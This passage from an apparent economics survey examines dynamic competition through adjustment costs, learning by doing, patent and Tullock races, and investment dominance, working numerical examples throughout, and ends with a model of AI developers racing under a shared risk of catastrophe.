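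In a two-year example, each of two firms sells 1.5 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production itself is free. In the one-shot price-setting (Bertrand) equilibrium, each firm charges 1 and sells 1. Suppose that changing output between the two years costs half the square of the change, and that in the first year firm 1 charges 0.70 while firm 2 charges 1. Firm 1 then sells 1.30 and firm 2 sells 0.85.

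Firm 2 enters the second year smaller, and expanding would be costly. If firm 1 went back to a price of 1, firm 2 would charge 1.05, giving up some sales to grow more slowly. But firm 1 is now large, and shrinking is costly too, so it charges only about 0.91. Prices within the second year are still complements, so firm 1's low price pulls firm 2's price down from 1.05, though only to about 1.02. Overall, firm 1's price cut in the first year makes firm 2 charge more in the second.

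Here, being smaller always makes firm 2 less inclined to cut its price, while facing a larger, cheaper rival always makes it more inclined to. With linear demand and equal adjustment costs, the first effect is stronger in the two-year version, whatever the size of those costs.

Each firm profits when its rival charges more, so each has a reason to undercut the Bertrand price. If only one firm did so, its rival would compete less aggressively. When both do, they stay the same size and neither competes less aggressively, but both are left with lower prices. Economists call this Stackelberg warfare, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's leader-follower model, because both firms are trying to lead.

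In one of Jun and Vives's infinite-horizon numerical examples, the Bertrand price is 0.333 and the Markov steady-state price is 0.318. The gap implies that if one firm permanently raised its price by 1 cent, the second firm would lower its own by a discounted average of about 0.15 cents. In the one-shot game, the second firm would raise its price by 0.25 cents.

Contemporaneous complementarity still holds, but the reaction reverses because the firm anticipates the rival's next move. A rival with an unusually high price will soon cut it, and each cut takes customers from the firm, so the firm lowers its own price to avoid a costly drop in output. In the same example, for each unit by which the rival's price is higher, this effect lowers the firm's rate of price change by about 2.0 a year, while complementarity in the value function raises it by only about 1.4.

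The size of the effect depends mostly on how similar the products are. Jun and Vives measure similarity from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With an adjustment cost λ of 100 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the long-run price is 21 per cent below Bertrand at a similarity of 0.95, 7.6 per cent below at 0.7 and less than 1 per cent below at 0.3.

The gap grows as the firms become more patient and disappears as they come to care only about the present. It remains, however, as the adjustment cost approaches zero. The rival then reacts more strongly to the firm's price but also corrects its own price faster, and the ratio between the two approaches a positive number. The one-shot outcome returns only when the adjustment cost is exactly zero.

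The reversal requires the firms to be about equally slow to adjust. Jun and Vives point out that losing customers cannot make a firm with no adjustment cost price less aggressively. If its slower rival raises its price and sells less, only the rival has a higher marginal cost the next year, and both firms then charge more. In the two-year version with linear demand, a firm's price increase leads its rival to charge more the next year if the firm's adjustment cost is more than twice its rival's. The slower firm then has a reason to raise its price to influence the faster one, while the faster firm still has a reason to cut its price.

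### Learning by doing

With learning by doing, a firm's costs fall as it produces more. Jun and Vives remark that the same basic force operates when firms have a learning curve and knowledge does not leak between them. A price cut moves sales, and the experience gained from them, from the rival to the firm, so the firm's later costs are lower and the rival's higher than they would otherwise have been.

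The two-year example also works without the adjustment cost if each unit sold in the first year reduces the cost of every unit in the second. When firm 1 cuts its first-year price, firm 2 loses experience, which raises firm 2's second-year price. Firm 1's lower second-year price offsets only half of that increase, so a price cut today again leads to a higher rival price tomorrow. With learning, though, a temporary cut can have a permanent effect, because the experience may never fade.

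Fudenberg and Tirole's (1983) *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance* compares firms that consider how their learning affects their rivals with firms that ignore this effect. Output rises over time when firms ignore the effect, but it can fall when they consider it, because they produce more at the start to gain an advantage. Suppose two firms sell identical products, the price would exceed their initial unit cost by 1 if nothing were sold, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. Each unit a firm produces in the first year cuts its second-year unit cost by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, firms that ignore the effect on their rival each produce 0.393 in the first year and 0.399 in the second, while firms that consider it each produce 0.414 and then 0.402.

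Experience can also turn a small lead into a lasting one. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994), two firms with different products compete on price for one buyer after another, and each sale moves the winner down its learning curve. A firm therefore treats the next sale as partly an investment. Suppose a unit costs 5 to make, and the firm would be worth 12 next period if it wins the sale but 9 if it loses. With a discount factor of 0.9, its effective cost is 5 − 0.9 × (12 − 9) = 2.3, so it may charge less than the unit costs to make.

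Cabral and Riordan define increasing dominance as a leader being more likely than its rival to make the next sale, and increasing increasing dominance as that probability also rising with the length of the lead. Under the stronger property, a sale today makes the rival less likely to sell tomorrow, which is a form of intertemporal substitutability. They prove that both properties hold if firms are sufficiently impatient or sufficiently patient.

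In between, neither property is guaranteed, even when two sales are enough to reach the bottom of the learning curve. The leader has lower costs, but the follower may value the next sale more. If a unit costs the leader 5 and the follower 6, and winning is worth an extra 2 to the leader and 4 to the follower, the follower has the lower effective cost, 2 against 3. Athey and Schmutzler study the related question of when leaders invest more than followers. If firms can avoid fixed costs by leaving the market, a leader may also set a predatory price to push the follower out.

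When the probability does rise with the length of the lead, the ability to learn helps society but leaves both firms worse off, because they compete away its benefits in the price war over early sales.

Adjustment costs alone do not produce such dominance. In Jun and Vives's model, firms end up the same size even if they start at different sizes, because the larger firm prices less aggressively and the smaller one catches up. Intertemporal substitutability therefore does not determine whether leads grow or shrink.

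Firms can also lose know-how as staff leave or methods fall out of use. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite, 2010) adds this to a model much like Cabral and Riordan's and finds that forgetting can make pricing more aggressive and the market more concentrated. It can also create multiple equilibria. In Cabral and Riordan's model, firms never lose know-how, which helps explain why it has a single symmetric equilibrium. When firms can lose it, their expectations can become self-fulfilling. If both firms expect that only one of them can prosper in the end, they compete hard for an early lead and one comes to dominate. If they expect to coexist, they have less reason to compete so hard. Data on costs and learning rates would not be enough to predict which of these happens.

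### When knowledge leaks to rivals

So far, experience has benefited only the firm that gained it. If experience leaks, a firm that expands now also lowers its rival's later costs, and the rival may then expand too. In the example with identical products, if a fraction θ of each firm's learning reaches the other, one more unit of output from firm 1 in the first year changes firm 2's output in the second by 0.5(2θ − 1)/3. Outputs are therefore intertemporal substitutes when θ is below one half and complements when it is above, the same threshold as for leaked cost reductions in the earlier Cournot example.

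Fudenberg and Tirole found that a little diffusion raises output if firms ignore their effect on rivals and lowers it if they take that effect into account. First-year output in the example follows the same pattern:

| Share of learning that leaks | Firms ignore the effect on their rival | Firms take it into account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.393 | 0.414 |
| 0.2 | 0.395 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
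| 0.8 | 0.401 | 0.387 |

Firms that ignore the effect produce more as leakage rises, because they expect to sell more in the second year and lower costs are then worth more. Firms that take it into account lose their reason to produce aggressively at the start. When leakage exceeds one half, they hold back to avoid helping a competitor.

When firms compete on price, the threshold depends on how similar the products are. In the two-year price example, if sales respond half as strongly to the rival's price as to a firm's own, the sign changes once about 29 per cent of the learning leaks. If they respond nine tenths as strongly, the sign changes at about 76 per cent. When the products are nearly identical, almost all the learning has to leak before a price cut stops making the rival softer.

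Kogan, El Ouardighi and Chernonog (2016), in *Learning by doing with spillovers*, studied a richer version with random shocks and firms that form conjectures about each other's responses. They found that over a limited period, firms committed to a path may produce more than firms that can react, as in the last row of the table. But they associate proprietary learning with strategic complementarity and spillovers with substitutability, which is the opposite of the usage here. Their terms seem to refer to something other than the effect of one firm's output today on the other's output tomorrow, so the labels are not interchangeable between the two models.

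### What would have to be true of AI development

Jun and Vives's reversal applies directly to AI companies only if serving more users is slow and expensive while changing prices is easy. This seems plausible, since a company can change its price list in a day but needs months or years to build a data centre. The reversal also assumes that firms serve all demand, which is more doubtful. A company short of chips can impose usage limits, and a price cut then wins it fewer customers and does less to shrink its rival. The companies would also have to be similarly slow to adjust, but a cloud provider that can move chips over from other work may be much more flexible than a laboratory that rents them under long contracts.

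Even if all this held, it would show substitutability in prices and market share, not in research speed. A price cut affects the technology race only if customers help a developer improve its models.

Some AI developers get training data by serving customers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. This is close to textbook learning by doing. But accepting a line of code gives an immediate and clear signal, which is much harder to get for a research project that takes weeks. If developers can get most of their training signal from problems they generate and check themselves, losing customers reduces their revenue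 but does little to slow their learning.

Another kind of learning happens inside the laboratory, when models speed up research. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve algorithms, had made an important component of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. This cut total training time by 1 per cent.

A rival cannot take this kind of experience away by cutting its prices. In the two-year price example, firm 1's improvement would then reduce its own later cost and leave firm 2's unchanged. Firm 2's price would change only because a cheaper competitor pushes it down, so prices would be complements over time. But firm 2 would also sell less, so investments in research would be substitutes, as in the earlier Cournot example. The speed of a technology race depends on these investments rather than on prices.

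If models sped up research strongly enough, the steady-state results would no longer apply. Those results require a negative β, which means that a developer ahead of its long-run level slows down. If progress instead made further progress ever easier, a developer might keep accelerating and never reach a steady state to compare with the one-shot game. Rapid change could also cause the forgetting that Besanko and colleagues study, if each new generation of models made much of the experience gained with the previous one obsolete.

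Leakage in AI can be very large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training an open model with 32 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems and was rewarded for good answers, it scored 47.0 per cent on a demanding school mathematics competition. When it was instead trained to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by the much larger R1 model, it scored 72.6 per cent. Imitating the stronger model presumably also cost far less.

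DeepSeek chose to let its knowledge out when it published R1's weights. A company that sells access without releasing weights or showing its models' full reasoning leaks less, although customers may still train on the answers they buy. How much leaks while a lead is still valuable matters more than how much leaks eventually. If a rival can copy an advance within weeks, the developer has mostly taught its competitor. If copying takes a year, and the leader uses that time to win customers and apply the advance in its own research, the advance may discourage the rival even though everything eventually leaks.

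## Leads, catching up and overtaking

A developer's reaction to a rival's advance may depend on which of them was ahead. A leader whose lead shrinks has a reason to speed up, but a laggard that falls further behind may conclude that it has lost and slow down. Speeds can then be complements for the leader and substitutes for the laggard, and the two developers switch roles if the laggard overtakes the leader.

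### A race to two wins

Suppose two developers fight a series of battles, and the first to win two collects a prize worth 1. In each battle they choose their efforts at the same time, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total effort. Effort costs 1 per unit, win or lose. Economists call each such battle a Tullock contest. *Best-of-Three Contests* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on a race of this kind.

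A player's stake in a battle is its expected payoff after winning minus its expected payoff after losing. If the stake is v and the rival's effort is y, the best reply is √(vy) − y. When the players' stakes are v₁ and v₂, player 1's equilibrium effort is v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)² and player 2's is v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)².

If each player has one win, the next battle decides the race. Each player then has a stake of 1, makes an effort of 0.25, and expects a payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

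If one player leads by one win to nil, it gets 1 if it wins the next battle and 0.25 if it loses, because a loss would leave the players level. Its stake is therefore 0.75. The laggard gets 0.25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 0.25. The leader's effort is 0.75² × 0.25, or 0.141, and the laggard's is 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.047. The leader wins this battle three times in four and expects 0.672 from the rest of the race, while the laggard expects 0.016. At the start, each player's stake is the difference between these two values, 0.656, and its effort is a quarter of that, 0.164.

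The slope of the best reply is ½√(v/y) − 1. For the leader, v/y is 0.75/0.047, or 16, so the slope is +1. For the laggard, v/y is 0.25/0.141, or 16/9, so the slope is −1/3. When the players are level, y is a quarter of v, so the slope is zero.

| Score and player | Stake | Effort | Slope of best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0, either player | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 1–0, leader | 0.75 | 0.141 | +1 |
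| 1–0, laggard | 0.25 | 0.047 | −1/3 |
| 1–1, either player | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The signs differ because extra effort matters most in a close battle. A laggard that tries harder makes the battle closer, so the leader gains more from extra effort. A leader that tries harder makes it more one-sided, so the laggard gains less from extra effort.

If a rule capped the laggard's effort at 0.040, the leader would reduce its own from 0.141 to 0.133. If the rule instead capped the leader's effort at 0.120, the laggard would raise its own from 0.047 to 0.053.

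The zero slopes at the start are a little misleading because they leave out the effect on later battles. Suppose a rule caps player 1's effort at 0.120 in the first battle only. Player 2's effort in that battle barely changes, falling from 0.164 to 0.161. But player 2 now wins the battle 57 per cent of the time, and leaders try three times as hard as laggards, so its expected effort in the second battle rises from 0.094 to 0.101. This is intertemporal substitutability, where reducing one player's effort now increases the other's effort later.

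A race to three wins is long enough for the lead to change hands. At 1–0, the leader's effort is 0.119 and the laggard's is 0.027. If the laggard equalises, both efforts rise to 0.164. If it then wins again to lead 2–1, its effort falls slightly to 0.141, while the effort of the player it has overtaken drops to 0.047. At 2–0, the race is nearly over in practice, with the leader's effort at 0.014 and the laggard's below 0.001.

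### Discouraged laggards

In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) finds a discouragement effect of this kind in races, tugs-of-war and elimination tournaments, and uses it to explain why competitors often spend much less in total than the prize is worth. In the race to two wins, the players spend 0.64 on average for a prize of 1.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) provides the standard result for technology races. Its main model is like a tug-of-war, with a single number giving the position of the race between two finishing lines. The leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. A follower's success therefore makes both competitors speed up until they are level. If the follower then takes the lead, it tries harder than its rival. In a second model, each competitor has its own distance to the finish, and the same results hold under certain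 conditions.

Grossman and Shapiro (1987) reach the same conclusion in *Dynamic R&D Competition* for a two-stage patent race, where the state is the number of stages each firm has completed. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up. In the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players also exerted the most effort and followers the least.

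How discouraged a laggard becomes depends on how much luck there is in each battle. In an all-pay auction, the player who exerts more effort always wins, so a laggard with less at stake has little hope. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* compares this with a Tullock contest, where the weaker side sometimes wins. In that contest, players keep exerting effort until the last battle, and the advantage is likely to shift from one player to the other.

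### Preemption and leapfrogging

When luck plays no part, even a tiny lead can decide the race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the first player to reach the finishing line wins an indivisible prize. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival; otherwise, the rival affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, shows that luck in making the discovery is not enough to prevent this. In their basic model, a firm either does research at a fixed rate or drops out for good. The state is each firm's experience, measured by its time spent on research, and more experience means a higher chance of discovery. One firm could make a profit alone, but each would expect a loss if both stayed in until the end.

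If firm 1 starts slightly earlier, firm 2 drops out at once. If both stayed in, firm 1 would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile whatever firm 2 did, and firm 2 would then have to leave. Firm 2 expects this, so it has no reason to pay for research until then. Its chance of making the discovery might be almost as good as firm 1's, but it cannot become the more likely winner. The authors call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small headstart.

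Firm 2 may stay in if it can leapfrog firm 1. In the extended model, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final product, and the state also includes which firms have made this invention. A firm with less experience may be lucky and make it first, and the former leader may then drop out. Depending on the parameters, the follower leaves at the start, leaves after a certain time, or stays until one firm wins, unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early.

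Leapfrogging is also possible if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. In a third version of the model, a firm can advance one step at a time or pay more than twice as much to advance two. The firms choose simultaneously and then see each other's moves. A follower that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues one step at a time. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both take two steps at a time.

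Suppose the leading firm has one step to go and the follower has two. The prize is 10, one step costs 0.8 and two cost 2. If the leader takes only one step, the follower can take two and tie for the prize. If the leader takes two, it wins outright, and the follower would do better to drop out. But if the follower drops out, the leader would do better to take one step, which is cheaper. Both firms therefore randomize. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps with probability 0.6, and the follower takes two with probability 0.24 and otherwise drops out.

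As the delay shrinks to zero, the leader can respond in time to any spurt by the follower, and the outcome approaches ε-preemption. Better monitoring thus reduces racing, as in the arms race described earlier, but here it does so by making the follower give up.

Preemption can also fail because firms expect retaliation. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) studies two firms that add to their capital over time and cannot sell it. The state consists of both capital stocks and the condition of the market. In some Markov perfect equilibria, extra investment by one firm leads the other to invest more, so neither gains by rushing. In another, firms follow simpler rules and invest so aggressively that new investment just covers its cost. The game has a range of equilibria between these levels of aggression, so technology and demand alone do not determine how strongly a firm reacts.

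### When the laggard works harder

In all these models, progress brings a firm nearer to the prize and so gives it more reason to put effort into research. Doraszelski's model, where the state is both firms' knowledge stocks, also has an opposing effect. A firm with a large knowledge stock may make the discovery even without further research, so it can do less. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

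Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters. In the half where the chance of discovery rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower always works harder than the leader and the gap between them closes, apart from a few cases with numerical problems. The follower never overtakes the leader in knowledge, because the firms are identical and their knowledge stocks evolve without randomness, but it can still make the discovery first. In one example, the leader starts with 150 per cent of the long-run stock and the follower with nothing, and the follower wins 28 per cent of the time.

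A laggard that works harder than the leader is not necessarily reacting to the leader. Suppose that, in the race to two wins, winning the first battle gives the leader know-how that replaces 0.10 units of effort in the second. The leader then needs to add only 0.041 to reach its previous total of 0.141, while the laggard still puts in 0.047. The laggard now works harder than the leader, but the best-reply slopes are still +1 for the leader and −1/3 for the laggard, so the laggard would cut back if the leader added a little more effort.

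Doraszelski's results show the same distinction. When the chance of discovery depends only on accumulated knowledge, a leader may raise its effort as its rival learns more, but a laggard always lowers its own. When current effort also raises the chance of discovery directly, a laggard may raise its effort too. In one such case, a firm with 0.3 units of knowledge does so when a rival with 0.4 units learns a little more. The reason is the same as in Lee and Wilde's race, where a faster rival ends the spending sooner.

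Whether a firm responds to a better-informed rival with more or less effort can depend on the size of the prize. In Doraszelski's example, firms reduce their effort when the prize is worth 0.00435 and increase it when the prize is worth 100 times as much. Across most parameter combinations, however, a rival's knowledge affects a firm's effort much less than the firm's own knowledge does.

The pure knowledge effect is weaker if knowledge has increasing returns. When the chance of discovery rises with the square of knowledge, the follower works harder than the leader from every position in only 13 per cent of the parameter combinations. More often, the follower works less at first and starts to catch up once it knows enough. Doraszelski points out that the result might change if past knowledge were useful only in combination with current effort, because a leader would then have more reason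 to continue. That assumption probably describes AI laboratories better, since know-how produces no new model until a laboratory pays for a training run.

A firm's position in its existing market also matters. Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2020) model firms that already sell one product and compete to introduce another. When investment costs are equal, the firm with more knowledge should spend more on research than its rival only if its share of the existing market is substantially smaller. This is presumably because the new product takes sales from the old one, and a firm with a larger share has more sales to lose.

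### Races that never end

AI development has no obvious finish line, so a leader may have to defend its position repeatedly. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race between two firms in which the state is the difference between the numbers of innovations they have introduced. The state changes randomly, with probabilities that depend on the firms' efforts. Firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to secure a lasting lead, and a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to prevent its rival from securing a lasting one.

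Competition is therefore not always fiercest when the firms are closest, although it is in Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war. After a lead change, the firm that has just fallen behind has a reason to speed up, while the new leader may not have one until its lead is longer. As the gap grows, a firm's reaction to its rival's success can thus switch between speeding up and slowing down more than once.

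Whether knowledge lasts also matters in these races. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) compares two versions of a race in which firms innovate one step at a time. Without knowledge accumulation, the leader increases its effort as the gap grows, to avoid future competition. When firms gain experience from research, the leader reduces its effort as its lead grows, and the follower catches up.

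A follower may also be able to use a different method. In *Two Ways to the Top*, each firm can use a standard or an unconventional method, and a follower that succeeds with either one immediately overtakes the leader. The further behind the follower is, the more of the leader's skills and equipment it has to replicate to use the standard method. This makes the standard method more expensive and the unconventional one relatively more attractive.

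### Why investments can be substitutes when prices are complements

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, give general conditions under which leaders invest more than laggards. Each firm's state is its cumulative progress in cutting costs or improving quality. In each period, firms invest and then compete in the product market.

A firm's profit is D × M, where D is the quantity it sells and M is its margin on each unit. If Y₁ is the firm's own state and Y₂ its rival's, the cross-derivative of profit is

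(∂D/∂Y₁)(∂M/∂Y₂) + (∂D/∂Y₂)(∂M/∂Y₁) + M(∂²D/∂Y₁∂Y₂) + D(∂²M/∂Y₁∂Y₂).

A firm's own progress usually raises its sales and its margin, while the rival's progress lowers both, so the first two terms are negative. The last two are zero if sales and margins are linear in the states. In that case, a rival's progress makes the firm's own progress less valuable, as in the earlier Cournot example, whether firms compete on price or quantity.

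Suppose each of two firms has a unit cost of 1 and sells 2 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. In equilibrium, each firm charges 2, sells 1 unit and earns a profit of 1. Each firm can invest to cut its unit cost by 0.3. If only one firm invests, its profit rises to 1.300 and its rival's falls to 0.922. If both invest, each earns 1.210. The investment is worth 0.300 if the rival does not invest and 0.288 if it does, so investments are substitutes even though prices are complements.

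Athey and Schmutzler note another exception besides leakage to rivals: investments in quality can be complements when they affect how similar the products are.

Leaders invest at least as much as laggards under four conditions:

- (i) Investments are strategic substitutes.
- (ii) A firm gains less from investing when its rival's state is higher.
- (iii) A firm gains more from investing when its own state is higher.
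- (iv) Investment does not cost leading firms too much more than it costs others.

Athey and Schmutzler call the result weak increasing dominance. It also requires firms to differ only in their states and the equilibrium to be unique in a limited sense. A leader's market share doesn't necessarily grow, since its rivals invest too and the market may expand.

In the example, suppose firm 1 has already made one cut of 0.3 and each firm can now make another. If the other firm does nothing, the new cut is worth 0.339 to firm 1 and 0.288 to firm 2. If the cut costs 0.31, only firm 1 would invest, whereas neither firm would invest at that cost if they were level.

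The result can hold without condition (i). If investments are complements, short-sighted leaders still invest more under conditions (ii) to (iv), provided each firm's payoff has a single peak in its own investment. This covers, for example, firms that cut prices to learn by doing. The fact that leaders invest more therefore does not show whether a laggard would respond to faster investment by speeding up or slowing down.

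Condition (iv) may fail when a new technology makes old expertise obsolete. Suppose the leader has already cut its cost by 0.3, and a new process would bring either firm's total cost reduction to 0.6. If the other firm does nothing, the process is worth 0.339 to the leader and 0.616 to the laggard. Even if only one firm can have the process, so that the leader would also be harmed if the laggard got it, the laggard has more at stake (0.691 against 0.515).

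### How patience can overturn the result

The four conditions are enough if firms ignore the future, and nearly enough if firms look ahead but commit to their investment plans at the start. Firms that look ahead and respond to each other's progress also invest to influence their rivals. With two firms, a finite horizon and quadratic payoffs, this motive reinforces the leader's advantage, because each firm's progress discourages the other.

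With three firms, later reactions can instead turn substitutes into complements. If firm 2 invests today, firm 3 may invest less tomorrow, which leaves firm 1 with a larger market and makes its own investment more valuable. Suppose firm 2's investment lowers the return on firm 1's by 2 this year but raises it by a net 3 next year because firm 3 invests less. The total effect is −2 + 3d, where d is the discount factor, so the investments of firms 1 and 2 become complements when d exceeds two thirds.

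Patience can have a similar effect with only two firms if their reactions are not linear. A firm's progress may then change how strongly its rival can be discouraged, which is the leverage effect from the two-stage games. Athey and Schmutzler argue that these extra effects are weighted by the discount factor, so only impatient firms can ignore them. They do not claim that patience generally reverses the result.

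### Overtaking with technology that anyone can buy

*The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) studies firms that do no research but can buy the latest technology from others. AI developers are partly in this position when they buy each new generation of chips from the same supplier. The model's state consists of both firms' unit costs and the lowest unit cost that current technology allows, which falls at random. The firms sell identical products, so the firm with the lower cost serves the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost.

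Suppose the market buys one unit per period, and the leader's cost is 2 while the laggard's is 5. The leader earns 3. A new machine would reduce either firm's cost to 1. If only the leader buys it, the leader earns 4. If only the laggard buys it, the laggard earns 1 and the former leader earns nothing. If both buy it, neither earns anything.

Each firm therefore gains 1 per period by buying if the other does not buy, and nothing if the other does, so the investments are substitutes for both the leader and the laggard. The leader has more to lose, but it cannot protect its profit by buying at the same time as the laggard.

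Michael Riordan and David Salant analysed a similar market and found that one firm does all the investing. It adopts new technology so often to keep its rival out that it uses up all its profits, and prices never fall. Iskhakov and colleagues show that this outcome is an equilibrium only if technology improves predictably, firms take turns, and time is continuous. The typical outcome is leapfrogging, in which prices stay flat until the laggard overtakes the leader and then drop permanently.

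When firms decide simultaneously, the model has a vast number of equilibria. In one, the same firm makes every investment, while in others the lead changes hands in complicated patterns, so knowing which firm is ahead is not enough to predict which will invest next. If firms take turns and technology improves in every period, there is only one equilibrium.

### What decides the sign

In a Tullock contest, the slope of player 1's best reply at equilibrium is (v₁ − v₂)/(2v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the players' stakes in the next battle. The player with more at stake responds to an increase in the rival's effort by raising their own, while the player with less at stake responds by lowering theirs. Being ahead matters only because it affects these stakes. The table shows how the stakes change under different assumptions.

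| Situation | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Leader's slope | Laggard's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to two wins, score 1–0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 | −0.33 |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.5 between battles | 0.875 | 0.125 | +3 | −0.43 |
| Race to three wins, score 2–0 | 0.328 | 0.016 | +10 | −0.48 |
| Race to two wins, score 1–0, but half of the laggard's wins take the whole prize | 0.875 | 0.625 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
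| Contest for the new process in the pricing example | 0.515 | 0.691 | −0.13 | +0.17 |

Impatience discourages the laggard because its reward is further away. Being two wins behind also discourages it, because a single win then gains it almost nothing. The chance of a jump narrows the difference between what the leader and the laggard gain from the next win, and the laggard's effort at 1–0 rises from 0.047 to 0.152. But a jump alone does not reverse the signs in a race for a single prize, because the leader always has at least as much to gain from the next win as the laggard. The signs reverse in the last row because the new process makes the leader's earlier progress worthless.

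Knowledge accumulation has a less direct effect. Know-how that replaces effort lets the leader spend less without changing either slope, while know-how that makes further effort more productive increases the leader's stake. How players pay for effort also matters, as it did in one-shot races. If spending stops once somebody wins, as in Doraszelski's race, a laggard with less at stake may still speed up in response to a faster rival.

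## A long AI race with a shared risk of disaster

In most of the races described so far, a firm that moves ahead hurts only its rival. If the technology is dangerous, a fast leader may also cause a disaster that ruins both firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this danger in a race without a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms race if the risk is low and can keep to a safe pace if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

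### The model

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus all its progress since. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

The risk depends on the frontier, which is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. When the frontier is a distance D above the threshold, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ(D), which never falls as D grows, and permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, existing models above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level. A follower's speed does not affect the risk unless the follower takes the lead.

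Until a disaster occurs, firm 1 earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂) per unit of time, where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r. Development costs nothing, so the only reasons to slow down are the danger of disaster and the rival's likely response.

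Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two pairs of Markov strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always race. The pacing profile has different instructions for different positions:

- Firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are already above it, they pause until it catches up, unless it is so far behind that they prefer to race.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
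- A firm that is ahead chooses its best reply to a follower that races. It may slow down at once, race a little further and then pause, or race forever.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If they pace together forever, each firm's future is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of its current profit. If they race, they face a hazard that may rise as they go. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard does, so the value of racing is R = 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard).

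### Three levels of risk

Theorem 1 of Fudenberg and Koh divides the possibilities into three regions.

| Effective hazard | Is the racing profile an equilibrium? | Can the firms pace together? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No Markov perfect equilibrium has them pace forever from a tie on safety |
| Between the two cutoffs, or equal to either | Yes | Yes, the pacing profile is an equilibrium |
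| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes, the pacing profile is an equilibrium |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If both firms slow down, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing together. A firm that races can always secure at least R, because it sets the frontier itself and the worst its rival can do is race too. Either firm would therefore abandon joint pacing. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down if its rival races regardless.

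Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead would rather spend some time on the safety threshold than keep racing, even if its rival never slows. This argument applies only to a leader. When the firms are level and the rival always races, slowing down doesn't reduce the risk, because the rival then sets the frontier. But strategies in a Markov perfect equilibrium must be optimal from unequal positions too, so it is not an equilibrium for both firms to always race.

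Theorem 1 compares only these two profiles, so it doesn't show that pacing is the sole Markov perfect equilibrium at high risk.

### A case between the cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The hazard is about 6.41 times the distance above safety, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. This lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so pacing together and racing are both equilibria. From a tie on safety, pacing together is worth 0.400 and racing is worth 0.345.

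The unit of time in these numbers is arbitrary. If r = 3 represents a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years, the effective hazard is 3 per cent a year, and the cutoffs are about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year. A firm racing against an idle rival would then increase its profit by only about 7 per cent a year, which is slow for an AI company. If its profit doubled every year instead, and safety still advanced at half speed, the racing profile would remain an equilibrium up to an effective hazard of about 35 per cent a year.

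Suppose one firm is on the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If both instead keep to the pace of safety once they are level, the leader gets 0.370.

The same formulas give the leader's payoff for other leads. The last column shows the minimum probability the leader must assign to the follower pacing after it catches up for slowing down to be worthwhile.

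| Lead | Slow down, then both pace | Slow down, then both race | Race throughout | Chance of joint pacing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.345 | 7% |
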